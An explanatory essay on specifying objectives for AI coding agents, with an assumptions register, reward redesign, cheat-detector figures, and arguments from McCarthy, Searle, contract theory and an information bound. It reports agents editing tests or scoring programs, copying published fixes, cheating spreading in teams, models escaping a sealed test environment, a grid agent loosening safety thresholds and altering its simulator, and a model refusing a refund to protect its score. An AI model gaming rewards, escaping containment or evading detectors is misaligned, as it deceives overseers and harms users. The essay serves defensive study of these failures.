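The register lists each assumption, the condition that would make it false, and the company's response. The guards and warning signs are proposals for this example.

| Assumption | Obstacle | Evidence | Guard | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact tests | The agent edits a test or the scoring program | A model trained on 80 hackable environments was willing to tamper with its reward | Run the tests on a clean copy that the agent cannot reach | The agent searches for the scoring program |
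| Correct tests | A test expects the wrong answer | Anthropic flagged over 10% of its environments for faults of several kinds | Reward confirmed reports of faulty tests | Many different solutions fail the same test |
| General solutions | The code recognises the test inputs | 7% of lone agents cheated when a test was wrong | Hidden tests with new inputs | Patches pass the visible tests but fail the hidden ones |
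| Coverage | No test checks the year 2100 | One of four passing patches got the main function wrong | Somebody writes hidden tests from the issue, without seeing the patch | Users reopen issues after a fix |
| Own work | The agent finds the published fix | Several runs did so in METR's 2025 tests | No internet access and no later project history | A patch closely matches the published one |
| Maintainability | The patch duplicates existing code | Maintainers would reject about half of older models' passing patches | Style checks, and blind review of a sample | Acceptance falls while the pass rate rises |
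| Review | Nobody reads the patch | 44.3% of 230 merged patches had no human reviewer on GitHub | Block merging until a named maintainer approves | Maintainers approve long patches within minutes |
| Teamwork | An agent sees a teammate's accepted cheat | 94% of such agents cheated, against 7% alone | Show agents only work that has passed the hidden tests | Several agents pass a test that honest solutions fail |

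Some warning signs, such as agents submitting identical code, would not help the company detect cheating. In Vaid's first experiment, every agent that cheated wrote original code.

Other signs of cheating depend on text that an agent can leave out, such as its written reasoning. Belenky and colleagues trained a small detector on records of agents working in a computer terminal. When set to flag 5% of honest runs, it caught 83% of the cheats, while GPT-5.4 acting as a judge caught 71%. The detector cost about one ten-thousandth as much. A version trained without the agents' written reasoning caught only 23%. It did best on commands that inspected the checking program, and missed cheats that looked like ordinary browsing of files.

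False alarms are also a problem when cheating is rare. If 8 patches in 1,000 are cheats, a detector that catches 83% of cheats and wrongly flags 5% of honest patches would flag about 7 cheats and 50 honest patches. About seven in eight flags would be false, and a maintainer who sees that every week may start to dismiss the real ones.

### The rewritten objective

The company's original instruction was "Fix the issue so that all tests pass." The new one gives the purpose and the reasons:

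*Fix the problem in the issue in a way that the maintainers can understand and change later. We use tests because they are quick, but they can be wrong or incomplete. Do not change a test or write code for particular test inputs, because that would hide the problem. Do not look for an existing fix, because new problems will not have one. If a correct fix cannot pass a test, stop and report the test. A correct report earns as much as a fix.*

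Vaid's instructions also forbade cheating, but most agents that saw a cheat accepted ignored the instructions, so the company has to change the reward as well. The amounts in this example are illustrative.

| Outcome | Old reward | New reward |
|---|---|---|
| Passes visible tests, hidden tests and style checks | 1 | 1 |
| Passes all tests but fails the style checks | 1 | 0.7 |
| Passes only the visible tests | 1 | 0 |
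| Correctly reports a faulty test | 0 | 1 |
| Wrongly reports a faulty test | 0 | −0.5 |
| Fails the visible tests | 0 | 0 |

The penalty for wrong reports discourages the agent from reporting a faulty test every time a problem is hard. If p is the probability that the test is faulty, a report earns p − 0.5(1 − p) on average. An agent with no other way to earn a reward therefore gains from a report only when p is above one third.

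For the calendar bug, hidden tests for 2028 and 2100 reduce the reward for patches A and B from 1 to 0. Patches C and D still earn the same reward, because style checks don't detect that forty tidy lines duplicate an existing function. Maintainers would notice the duplication in a blind review, but the company keeps their verdicts out of the reward because a held-out measure becomes less reliable once training optimises for it. An AI reviewer could score duplication during training, but its score would be another proxy and would need its own register.

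When the detector finds a likely cheat, the company discards every attempt at that task and withdraws the task until someone has repaired it. If the company discarded only the attempts that the detector caught, training would still reward the cheats that the detector missed.

For teams of agents, the company deletes the statement that passing the visible tests means acceptance, and shows agents only patches that have passed the hidden tests. It could instead have told agents that the record was for information only, but in Vaid's test this reduced GPT-4.1's cheating only from 86% to 80%. Nobody has yet tested whether removing rejected cheats from the record stops cheating from spreading, so filtering the record this way is a reasonable guess.

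### What the exercise cost

Suppose the company has 1,000 training tasks. Three people spend a day on the argument and the register, for a total of 24 hours. Writing hidden tests takes 15 minutes per task, or 250 hours. An audit flags 100 tasks, and repairing each takes half an hour, which adds 50 hours. The total is 324 hours, more than three quarters of it spent writing hidden tests.

Agents could write those tests, but someone would have to check them. In *Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked small open models to write tests for known bugs. A developer who sees a test run and fail on the buggy code will probably think it has detected the bug. Of 722 tests that did this, only 28.8% also passed once the bug was fixed, gave the same result on a repeat run and kept failing after an unrelated change. Most of the others failed for a reason unrelated to the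 bug. Stronger models would probably do better, but checking only that their tests run and fail on the buggy code would not show by how much.

Yan and colleagues also tried AI judges that read the agents' work. Four smaller judges added no reliable information beyond the visible result and the cost of the run. A larger judge added a little, but most of that information was also available from simple counts, such as how many times an agent had run its own test. The company can record these counts almost for free.

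Maintainers also have to keep reading patches, and 50 a month at 15 minutes each takes 12.5 hours. With an acceptance rate of 50%, a sample of that size has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, so it would reveal a collapse in quality but not a slow decline.

Several assumptions still have no safeguard. The hidden tests measure speed and security only if whoever wrote them thought to include them. The company also assumes that an issue describes what the user needs, and that code maintainers accept today will be easy to change in five years. In METR's study, maintainers rejected about a third of the human patches that their own projects had merged, so acceptance is an uncertain guide even to present quality. The detector depends on agents continuing to write down their reasoning as openly as they do now.

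### How a stronger agent would change the ranking

The company can rank the assumptions by how often each one fails and how much work a failure causes. Suppose that 500 of every 1,000 passing patches need 26 minutes of repair each, as METR's results for older models suggest. Those repairs take about 217 hours. If another 8 patches are cheats and each takes 10 hours to find and undo, they take 80 hours. The company should then spend money on maintainability first, because it accounts for more of the work.

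A stronger agent might leave only 100 patches in need of repair, which would take 43 hours. If it still cheated 8 times but hid each cheat well enough to take 40 hours to undo, undoing them all would take 320 hours. Apart from the 26 minutes and the older models' rejection rate, these figures are invented, but it is plausible that cheats would come to take more time than repairs. CyberScoop reports that the AI Security Institute found more capable models were not more likely to cheat, and Rogero finds that their cheating is more sophisticated.

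Intact tests would therefore move to the top of the list, followed by teamwork, because companies are likely to give stronger agents larger projects and more colleagues. Own work would also rise, because cutting off the internet may not keep a very capable agent away from a published fix. Anthropic mentions a disclosure by OpenAI that models had used an unknown vulnerability to escape a sealed test environment. Maintainability would fall, and correct tests might too if the agent became better at recognising and reporting wrong tests. The company should redo the ranking whenever it changes the model, starting with the guards that worked only because the previous agent could not get round them.

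## Can every assumption be stated?

The register for the coding agent has eight rows. The company could add a ninth assumption, that the test machine's clock is right, and a tenth, that the maintainers can read the language the comments are written in. Few people would bother to list these, but either could be false. Researchers in AI, philosophy and economics have each given reasons to think that such a list is endless, or would take too much work to finish.

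### The rowboat

The computer scientist John McCarthy wanted programs to decide what to do by logical deduction from written facts. This approach led to what he called the *qualification problem*. In *Circumscription* (1980), he illustrates it with a rowboat. To cross a river by rowboat, you need unbroken oars and rowlocks that fit each other. You can keep adding conditions until the rule for using a rowboat is almost impossible to apply, and somebody will still think of another.

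A deduction that an action will succeed is valid only if its premises rule out everything that could prevent success. But for any list of conditions for an everyday action, somebody can name one that is missing, so no such list lets a program deduce that it will get across the river. A satisfaction argument is also a deduction, so it has the same problem.

The first premise is a fact about logic. The second rests on examples, and McCarthy doesn't prove that the list of conditions is endless. Someone could also complete the list easily by adding "and nothing else prevents it". But McCarthy concedes that, taken literally, this means only that the boat can be used unless it can't. This added condition has the same fault as the premise that a higher score means more of the target.

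His own solution, *circumscription*, is to conjecture that the only obstacles are the ones that follow from the known facts. If the facts are that A, B and C are blocks, circumscription gives the conclusion that nothing else is a block. Learning that D is also a block removes that conclusion. Logicians call this reasoning *non-monotonic* because a new premise can remove a conclusion, which never happens in ordinary logic. A program that reasons this way can plan a crossing and drop the plan if it learns of a leak.

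McCarthy also discusses the puzzle of *Missionaries and Cannibals*, in which three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat that holds two, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. He imagines someone who suggests walking half a mile to a bridge, because the puzzle doesn't exclude one. If you exclude bridges, the person suggests a helicopter. If you explain the solution, the person objects that a sea monster might swallow the boat. Few people would answer this way, but a search over millions of policies can turn up solutions like the helicopter because it tries whatever nobody has excluded.

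So McCarthy gives good grounds for thinking that a complete list would be impractical and that any claim to have one is a conjecture, but he doesn't show that one is impossible. The problem persists beyond the logic-based programs he had in mind. *ProRAC* (2025) tested language models on reasoning about actions and linked some of their errors to the same problem.

### Steak in concrete

The philosopher John Searle made a similar argument about language in *Literal meaning* (1978). He argued that a sentence has conditions of satisfaction only against a background of assumptions. For an order, these conditions are what has to happen for someone to have obeyed it. In one of his later examples, a restaurant customer asks for a steak with fried potatoes. A waiter who delivers the steak to the customer's house, encased in concrete, has not done what the customer asked, although nothing in the wording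 rules this out.

Recanati (2002), in *The Limits of Expressibility*, finds three claims in Searle's examples:

1. Every utterance relies on an indefinite number of background assumptions.
2. In a situation where one of them is false, the conditions of satisfaction may change. If people bought lawns in strips, for instance, cutting the grass could mean slicing it.
3. Nobody can put these assumptions into the sentence without relying on further assumptions to interpret the new words.

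The third claim goes further than McCarthy's argument. Suppose the company tells its coding agent not to change a test, and the agent leaves the test alone but changes a file that the test reads. The company can add a definition of "change", but that definition will need interpreting too. If Searle is right, no text can state everything its own meaning depends on, so a complete list of assumptions would be impossible, however long somebody worked on it.

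It is impossible to state all the assumptions at once, but any particular one can be stated. A customer with reason to worry about concrete, for example, can mention it. Searle had earlier proposed that whatever can be meant can be said, and he insisted that this was consistent with his later view about assumptions. Recanati thinks the two views conflict if we take the earlier principle at face value. They are compatible if the principle means only that a speaker can always say directly what they would otherwise hint at, while the direct statement still needs a background.

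The total risk from unstated assumptions can be limited even if the list of them is endless. Suppose the unstated assumption most likely to fail does so 1% of the time, and each of the others fails half as often as the one before. The total risk is then at most 2%, and dealing with the first ten leaves about 0.002%. But optimisation can make these failures more likely. If a system scores higher when an unlikely assumption fails, training will favour behaviour that makes it fail, much as an optimiser drives features the objective doesn't mention to their lowest values.

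Searle later described the background as a set of capacities. According to Steiner (2009), in *Quel Arrière-plan pour l'esprit?*, these are mental capacities that do not themselves represent anything. Knowing how to carry a full plate might be an example. If part of the background consists of such capacities, a list of statements could not contain it. But Steiner argues that Searle's notion of the background is inadequate for his purposes, so this stronger claim is in dispute.

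### Peas, vases and courts

People manage with incomplete lists all the time. A seemingly complete contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 doesn't cover a hurricane that destroys the crop, or peas that arrive rotten. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) collects the reasons economists give for such gaps. The parties can't foresee everything, and thinking and drafting cost money. Courts can't verify some facts, and the parties sometimes prefer to leave a question open until they know more.

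Designers face most of the same limits when they write a reward, but Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that courts and customs help fill the gaps in a contract and not those in a reward. They imagine a woman whose contract pays her for each box she carries across a room. She walks around a vase in her path because she might otherwise have to pay for it, lose the job or feel guilty, so her contract in effect has an extra term. A robot rewarded only for each box it carries has no reason to avoid the vase.

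A general rule would not replace these institutions. The rule "change as little as possible" seems to protect the vase, but following it would be wrong if the boxes contain equipment that trauma patients urgently need. Following it may be right after all if the vase is sacred and the patients believe that breaking it would anger the gods.

This argument establishes that stating every term takes a lot of effort, and that making that effort can be a mistake even when completeness is possible. It also shows that gaps alone don't make an agreement fail, since ordinary contracts have them. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield only conjecture that any robust solution for AI will need norms from outside the reward. When they wrote in 2018, a robot often had little to go on besides its reward. A current language model has learned from a great deal of text about contracts and broken vases, so it may be able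 to supply the missing term, but that doesn't mean it will act on the term without a court or an employer to enforce it.

### How many bits a safe objective needs

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) formalise this worry in a theorem in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. In their model, a designer gives an agent a proxy reward for outcomes, fixed in advance. The agent then learns how its environment works and chooses the policy that maximises the proxy. The theorem gives a lower bound on how much information about the true reward the proxy must contain for the result to be safe.

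They define a catastrophic result using two baselines:

- The **contemporary value** is the best average result of a policy chosen with no information about the environment or the designer's wishes. A robot controlled by an untrained network, for example, falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless.
- The **primordial value** is the best average result of a highly capable agent that maximises an objective containing no such information. A superintelligent robot with an arbitrary objective might rearrange the world into something nobody would recognise.

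The argument concerns situations where the primordial value is close to zero and the contemporary value is much higher. A result counts as catastrophic if it falls below a threshold V between them. The bound is

information ≥ D / p.

Here p is the *attainability* of the most attainable outcome, meaning the chance that a capable agent could bring it about, averaged over the environments it might face. D depends on the threshold and on a number ε, the primordial value plus half its standard deviation:

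D = V log₂(V/ε) + (1 − V) log₂((1 − V)/(1 − ε)).

D measures how hard it is to pick out good outcomes, and it grows as ε shrinks. The division by p is there because the agent may be unable to reach the first good outcome the designer supplies. The designer then has to supply more until one is attainable, which takes about 1/p outcomes on average.

If V is 0.5 and ε is 0.01, D is about 2.3 bits. If p is one in a million, the proxy must contain at least 2.3 million bits of information about what the designer wants. A rater who chooses between two replies supplies at most one bit, so the designer would need more than two million comparisons. Aouad and colleagues trained their largest reward model on 300,000 comparisons.

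Marklund and colleagues suggest much larger numbers for a coding agent that maintains the software of a power grid. Each outcome is a complete record of future prompts, data and logs, which might take terabytes to describe, and the designer might need millions or billions of outcomes. The terabyte estimate is probably too pessimistic, because D includes only the information needed to pick out a safe outcome, not to describe it in full. Nobody knows what fraction of outcomes is safe, but if it is one in a thousand, picking one out takes about ten bits, however long the record is.

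The theorem also has demanding conditions. The objective must score outcomes rather than actions, and nobody may revise it. The designer's wishes must be independent of what the agent can achieve. The value of each outcome must also be independent of the value of every other outcome. This last condition is the least realistic, because someone who dislikes one blackout will probably dislike the next.

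Marklund and colleagues relax this last condition by sorting outcomes into groups that share a value, so that p becomes the chance of reaching a group. They argue that this may not help, since similar outcomes tend to be about equally attainable. That is plausible for groups of nearly identical outcomes, but a capable agent could almost always reach a group as broad as "the power stays on and nobody is hurt". Then p is close to 1, and the bound no longer rules out a short objective. The result therefore depends mainly on how broadly human values generalise, a question Marklund and colleagues mostly leave to future work.

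Their grid example illustrates the bound. An agent is rewarded for having few outages and for passing tests in a simulator. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. A designer who foresaw either trick could forbid it, but there may be too many tricks to foresee.

They also prove a more hopeful result, which they call *Goldilocks' Law*. Instead of maximising the proxy outright, a limited agent maximises

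λ × expected proxy reward − KL divergence from the uninformed policies,

where λ is the optimisation pressure. However little information the designer can supply, some proxy within that limit and some value of λ give a result better than the contemporary value. The only condition is that some of the best uninformed policies may turn out better than others. The theorem doesn't identify the right λ or promise a large gain. But it does mean that a designer with a very incomplete list can still get some benefit by optimising gently.

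Marklund and colleagues have therefore proved that a safe, fixed objective can be very hard to specify under their conditions, but it remains unproven whether specifying one is too hard for a real system.

### Smaller worlds and second chances

One reply to all four arguments is that a bounded task needs only a bounded list of assumptions. The usual representation of the missionaries puzzle uses three numbers, which count the missionaries, cannibals and boats on the starting bank. None of the 32 possible combinations involves a bridge or a helicopter, so nobody has to rule those out. A program that can only move between these combinations will still find the solution in 11 crossings. Similarly, leap years repeat every 400 years, so the company could check the calendar function on all 146,097 days of the cycle and would then need no coverage assumption about its results.

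McCarthy accepts this for puzzles, where by convention nothing exists beyond what the puzzle mentions or implies. For people at a real river, he says, it is only a conjecture. The reply works when somebody has limited the system's environment to what is on the list. For an agent, that means removing its internet access and keeping the scoring program out of reach. One assumption, that the barriers hold, then replaces many. It is easier to check, but it can still be false, as it was for the models that escaped a sealed test environment.

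Designers can also revise an objective when an assumption fails. Marklund and colleagues' bound doesn't cover such revisions, and they recommend studying them. The designer could give feedback while watching the agent, and the agent could ask about outcomes it is unsure of or learn about the designer's wishes from its surroundings. Parties to a contract often plan to renegotiate in case their assumptions fail.

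Revision works only if somebody notices the failure, the damage is repairable and the system accepts the change. Silent failures threaten the first condition, and a blackout across a whole grid would violate the second. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield warn that the third may not hold either, because an advanced system might withhold information to protect its original reward. The designer might then have to "buy out" the system, as one party to a contract pays the other to accept new terms. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think it may help if the system is uncertain about its objective and values human input. No one has proved when revision is enough. Still, the option to revise greatly shortens the list of assumptions a designer needs before starting, because the urgent ones are those whose failure would be invisible or irreversible.

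### Knowing an assumption and acting on it

Designers don't have to tell a modern chatbot that people don't want their steak in concrete, because large language models have learned from human writing much of the common sense that McCarthy hoped to write down. This is a strong reply to his argument, and it also explains why an instruction that includes reasons can cover cases its author never considered. But a designer can leave an assumption unwritten only if the model has learned it and acts on it.

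A question posted on the social network Mastodon became a popular test of this. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) quotes the original, in which someone wants to wash their car at a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. They should drive, because the car has to be at the car wash.

*The Model Says Walk* (2026) put versions of the question to seven models with public weights. Six preferred walking in every phrasing. Across this and two similar scenarios, those six answered 9 of 108 prompts correctly, while the seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, answered 16 of 18 correctly. As the distance varied, the models' preferences changed in much the same way as for a trip to a coffee shop, where nobody needs the car. The purpose of the trip did move the models towards driving, but by a roughly constant amount, so it was weighed against the distance when it should have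 determined the answer.

*BrainBench* (2026), where models averaged 40% on questions with an unstated physical constraint, attributes such errors to models failing to activate knowledge they already have. Both results date from March 2026, and today's strongest models may do much better. Reasoning before answering seems to help. In *From Knowing to Acting* (2026), models sometimes correctly judged that they needed a tool but didn't use it properly, and sometimes judged wrongly but acted correctly. The share of cases of the first kind exceeded the share of the second by 42.58 percentage points for one Qwen model, and by 1.96 for the version that reasons first. The difference could be small even if both kinds were common, but this is still a large improvement.

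*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes a similar *knowing-doing gap*, in which a model writes a correct algorithm for a problem and then fails to follow it. The practical solution is to have an ordinary interpreter run the code. Guards similarly enforce assumptions without relying on the agent to follow them. For example, even if the agent can state that it shouldn't change the tests, the company can still put them where the agent can't edit them.

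Models may be worse at holding back than at acting. *AgentAbstain* (2026) gave agents some tasks they should carry out and others they should decline or stop. Agents scored an average of 21 percentage points higher on the first kind, and none exceeded 60% on the combined score. Gemini 3 Flash was right 91.7% of the time when it should act and 43.6% of the time when it should not. Agents that were good at completing tasks were not meaningfully better at stopping when they should. This matters for linking assumptions because the right response to a false one is often to stop.

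Better reasoning won't always make a system act on the information it has. In the vending machine test, Gemini 4 Argon identified the item as defective but refused the refund to protect its score. Designers can therefore leave out assumptions that a system reliably applies by itself, but they need to write down, and preferably enforce, any assumption that the objective rewards it for ignoring.

To find out whether a model lacks an assumption or knows it but doesn't act on it, a team can ask the model whether the assumption matters, then put it in a situation where the assumption fails and see what it does. *STOCKTAKE* (2026) offers a way to score such tests by comparing each agent with an ideal reasoner that has only the information the agent has. Comparing the agent with one that knows everything wouldn't separate what the agent didn't know from what it knew but ignored. *STOCKTAKE* also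 uses the agent's written rationale to measure how long the agent takes to detect a problem and how often it then acts. A model that doesn't know an assumption needs to be told, while one that knows it and acts otherwise probably needs a different reward or a guard.

### When the list gets long

Adding every assumption to the instructions can make an agent perform worse. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) describes a prompting method that solved the car wash problem every time in a 10-line prompt, but only 0 to 30% of the time in a 60-line prompt for a real product. The two prompts differed in more than length, and this is only one problem. Still, the result is a reason to give an agent only the few assumptions that matter for its task, and to keep the full register for the people who supervise it.

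Those people can also draw the wrong conclusion from a long register. A register with forty rows suggests more careful designers than one with eight, but also an objective with more ways to fail. If each assumption has an independent 99% chance of being true, all eight hold 92% of the time and all forty only 67% of the time.

A register becomes a proxy itself if managers approve a release once every row has a guard. The target is a safe system, and the linking assumption is that the rows cover the serious risks. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe economic research on what tends to happen when only part of a job is measurable. Paying mechanics for each completed repair gives them a reason to mislead customers about what needs repairing. Paying teachers a fixed salary can be better than rewarding test scores, because the reward draws effort away from goals that are harder to measure. By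 the same reasoning, a team under pressure to complete its register will add rows that are easy to close, such as running tests on a clean copy, and spend less time on whether anyone will understand the code in five years. This is a prediction from other kinds of work, not a finding about AI developers.

A team can avoid overestimating how complete its register of assumptions is by checking it against recent failures. If 5 of the last 20 failures had causes that weren't listed, the register covered about three quarters of what went wrong. This estimate is a poor guide to rare disasters, which may not have happened yet.

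McCarthy thought a program needs to be able to represent the idea that something is wrong with the boat besides the leak. A register can have a similar row, with the assumption "nothing outside this list has gone wrong". Because this row isn't tied to a particular obstacle, its warning sign has to be general, such as a held-out measure that falls while the proxy rises. The guard is to stop optimising until somebody finds the cause.
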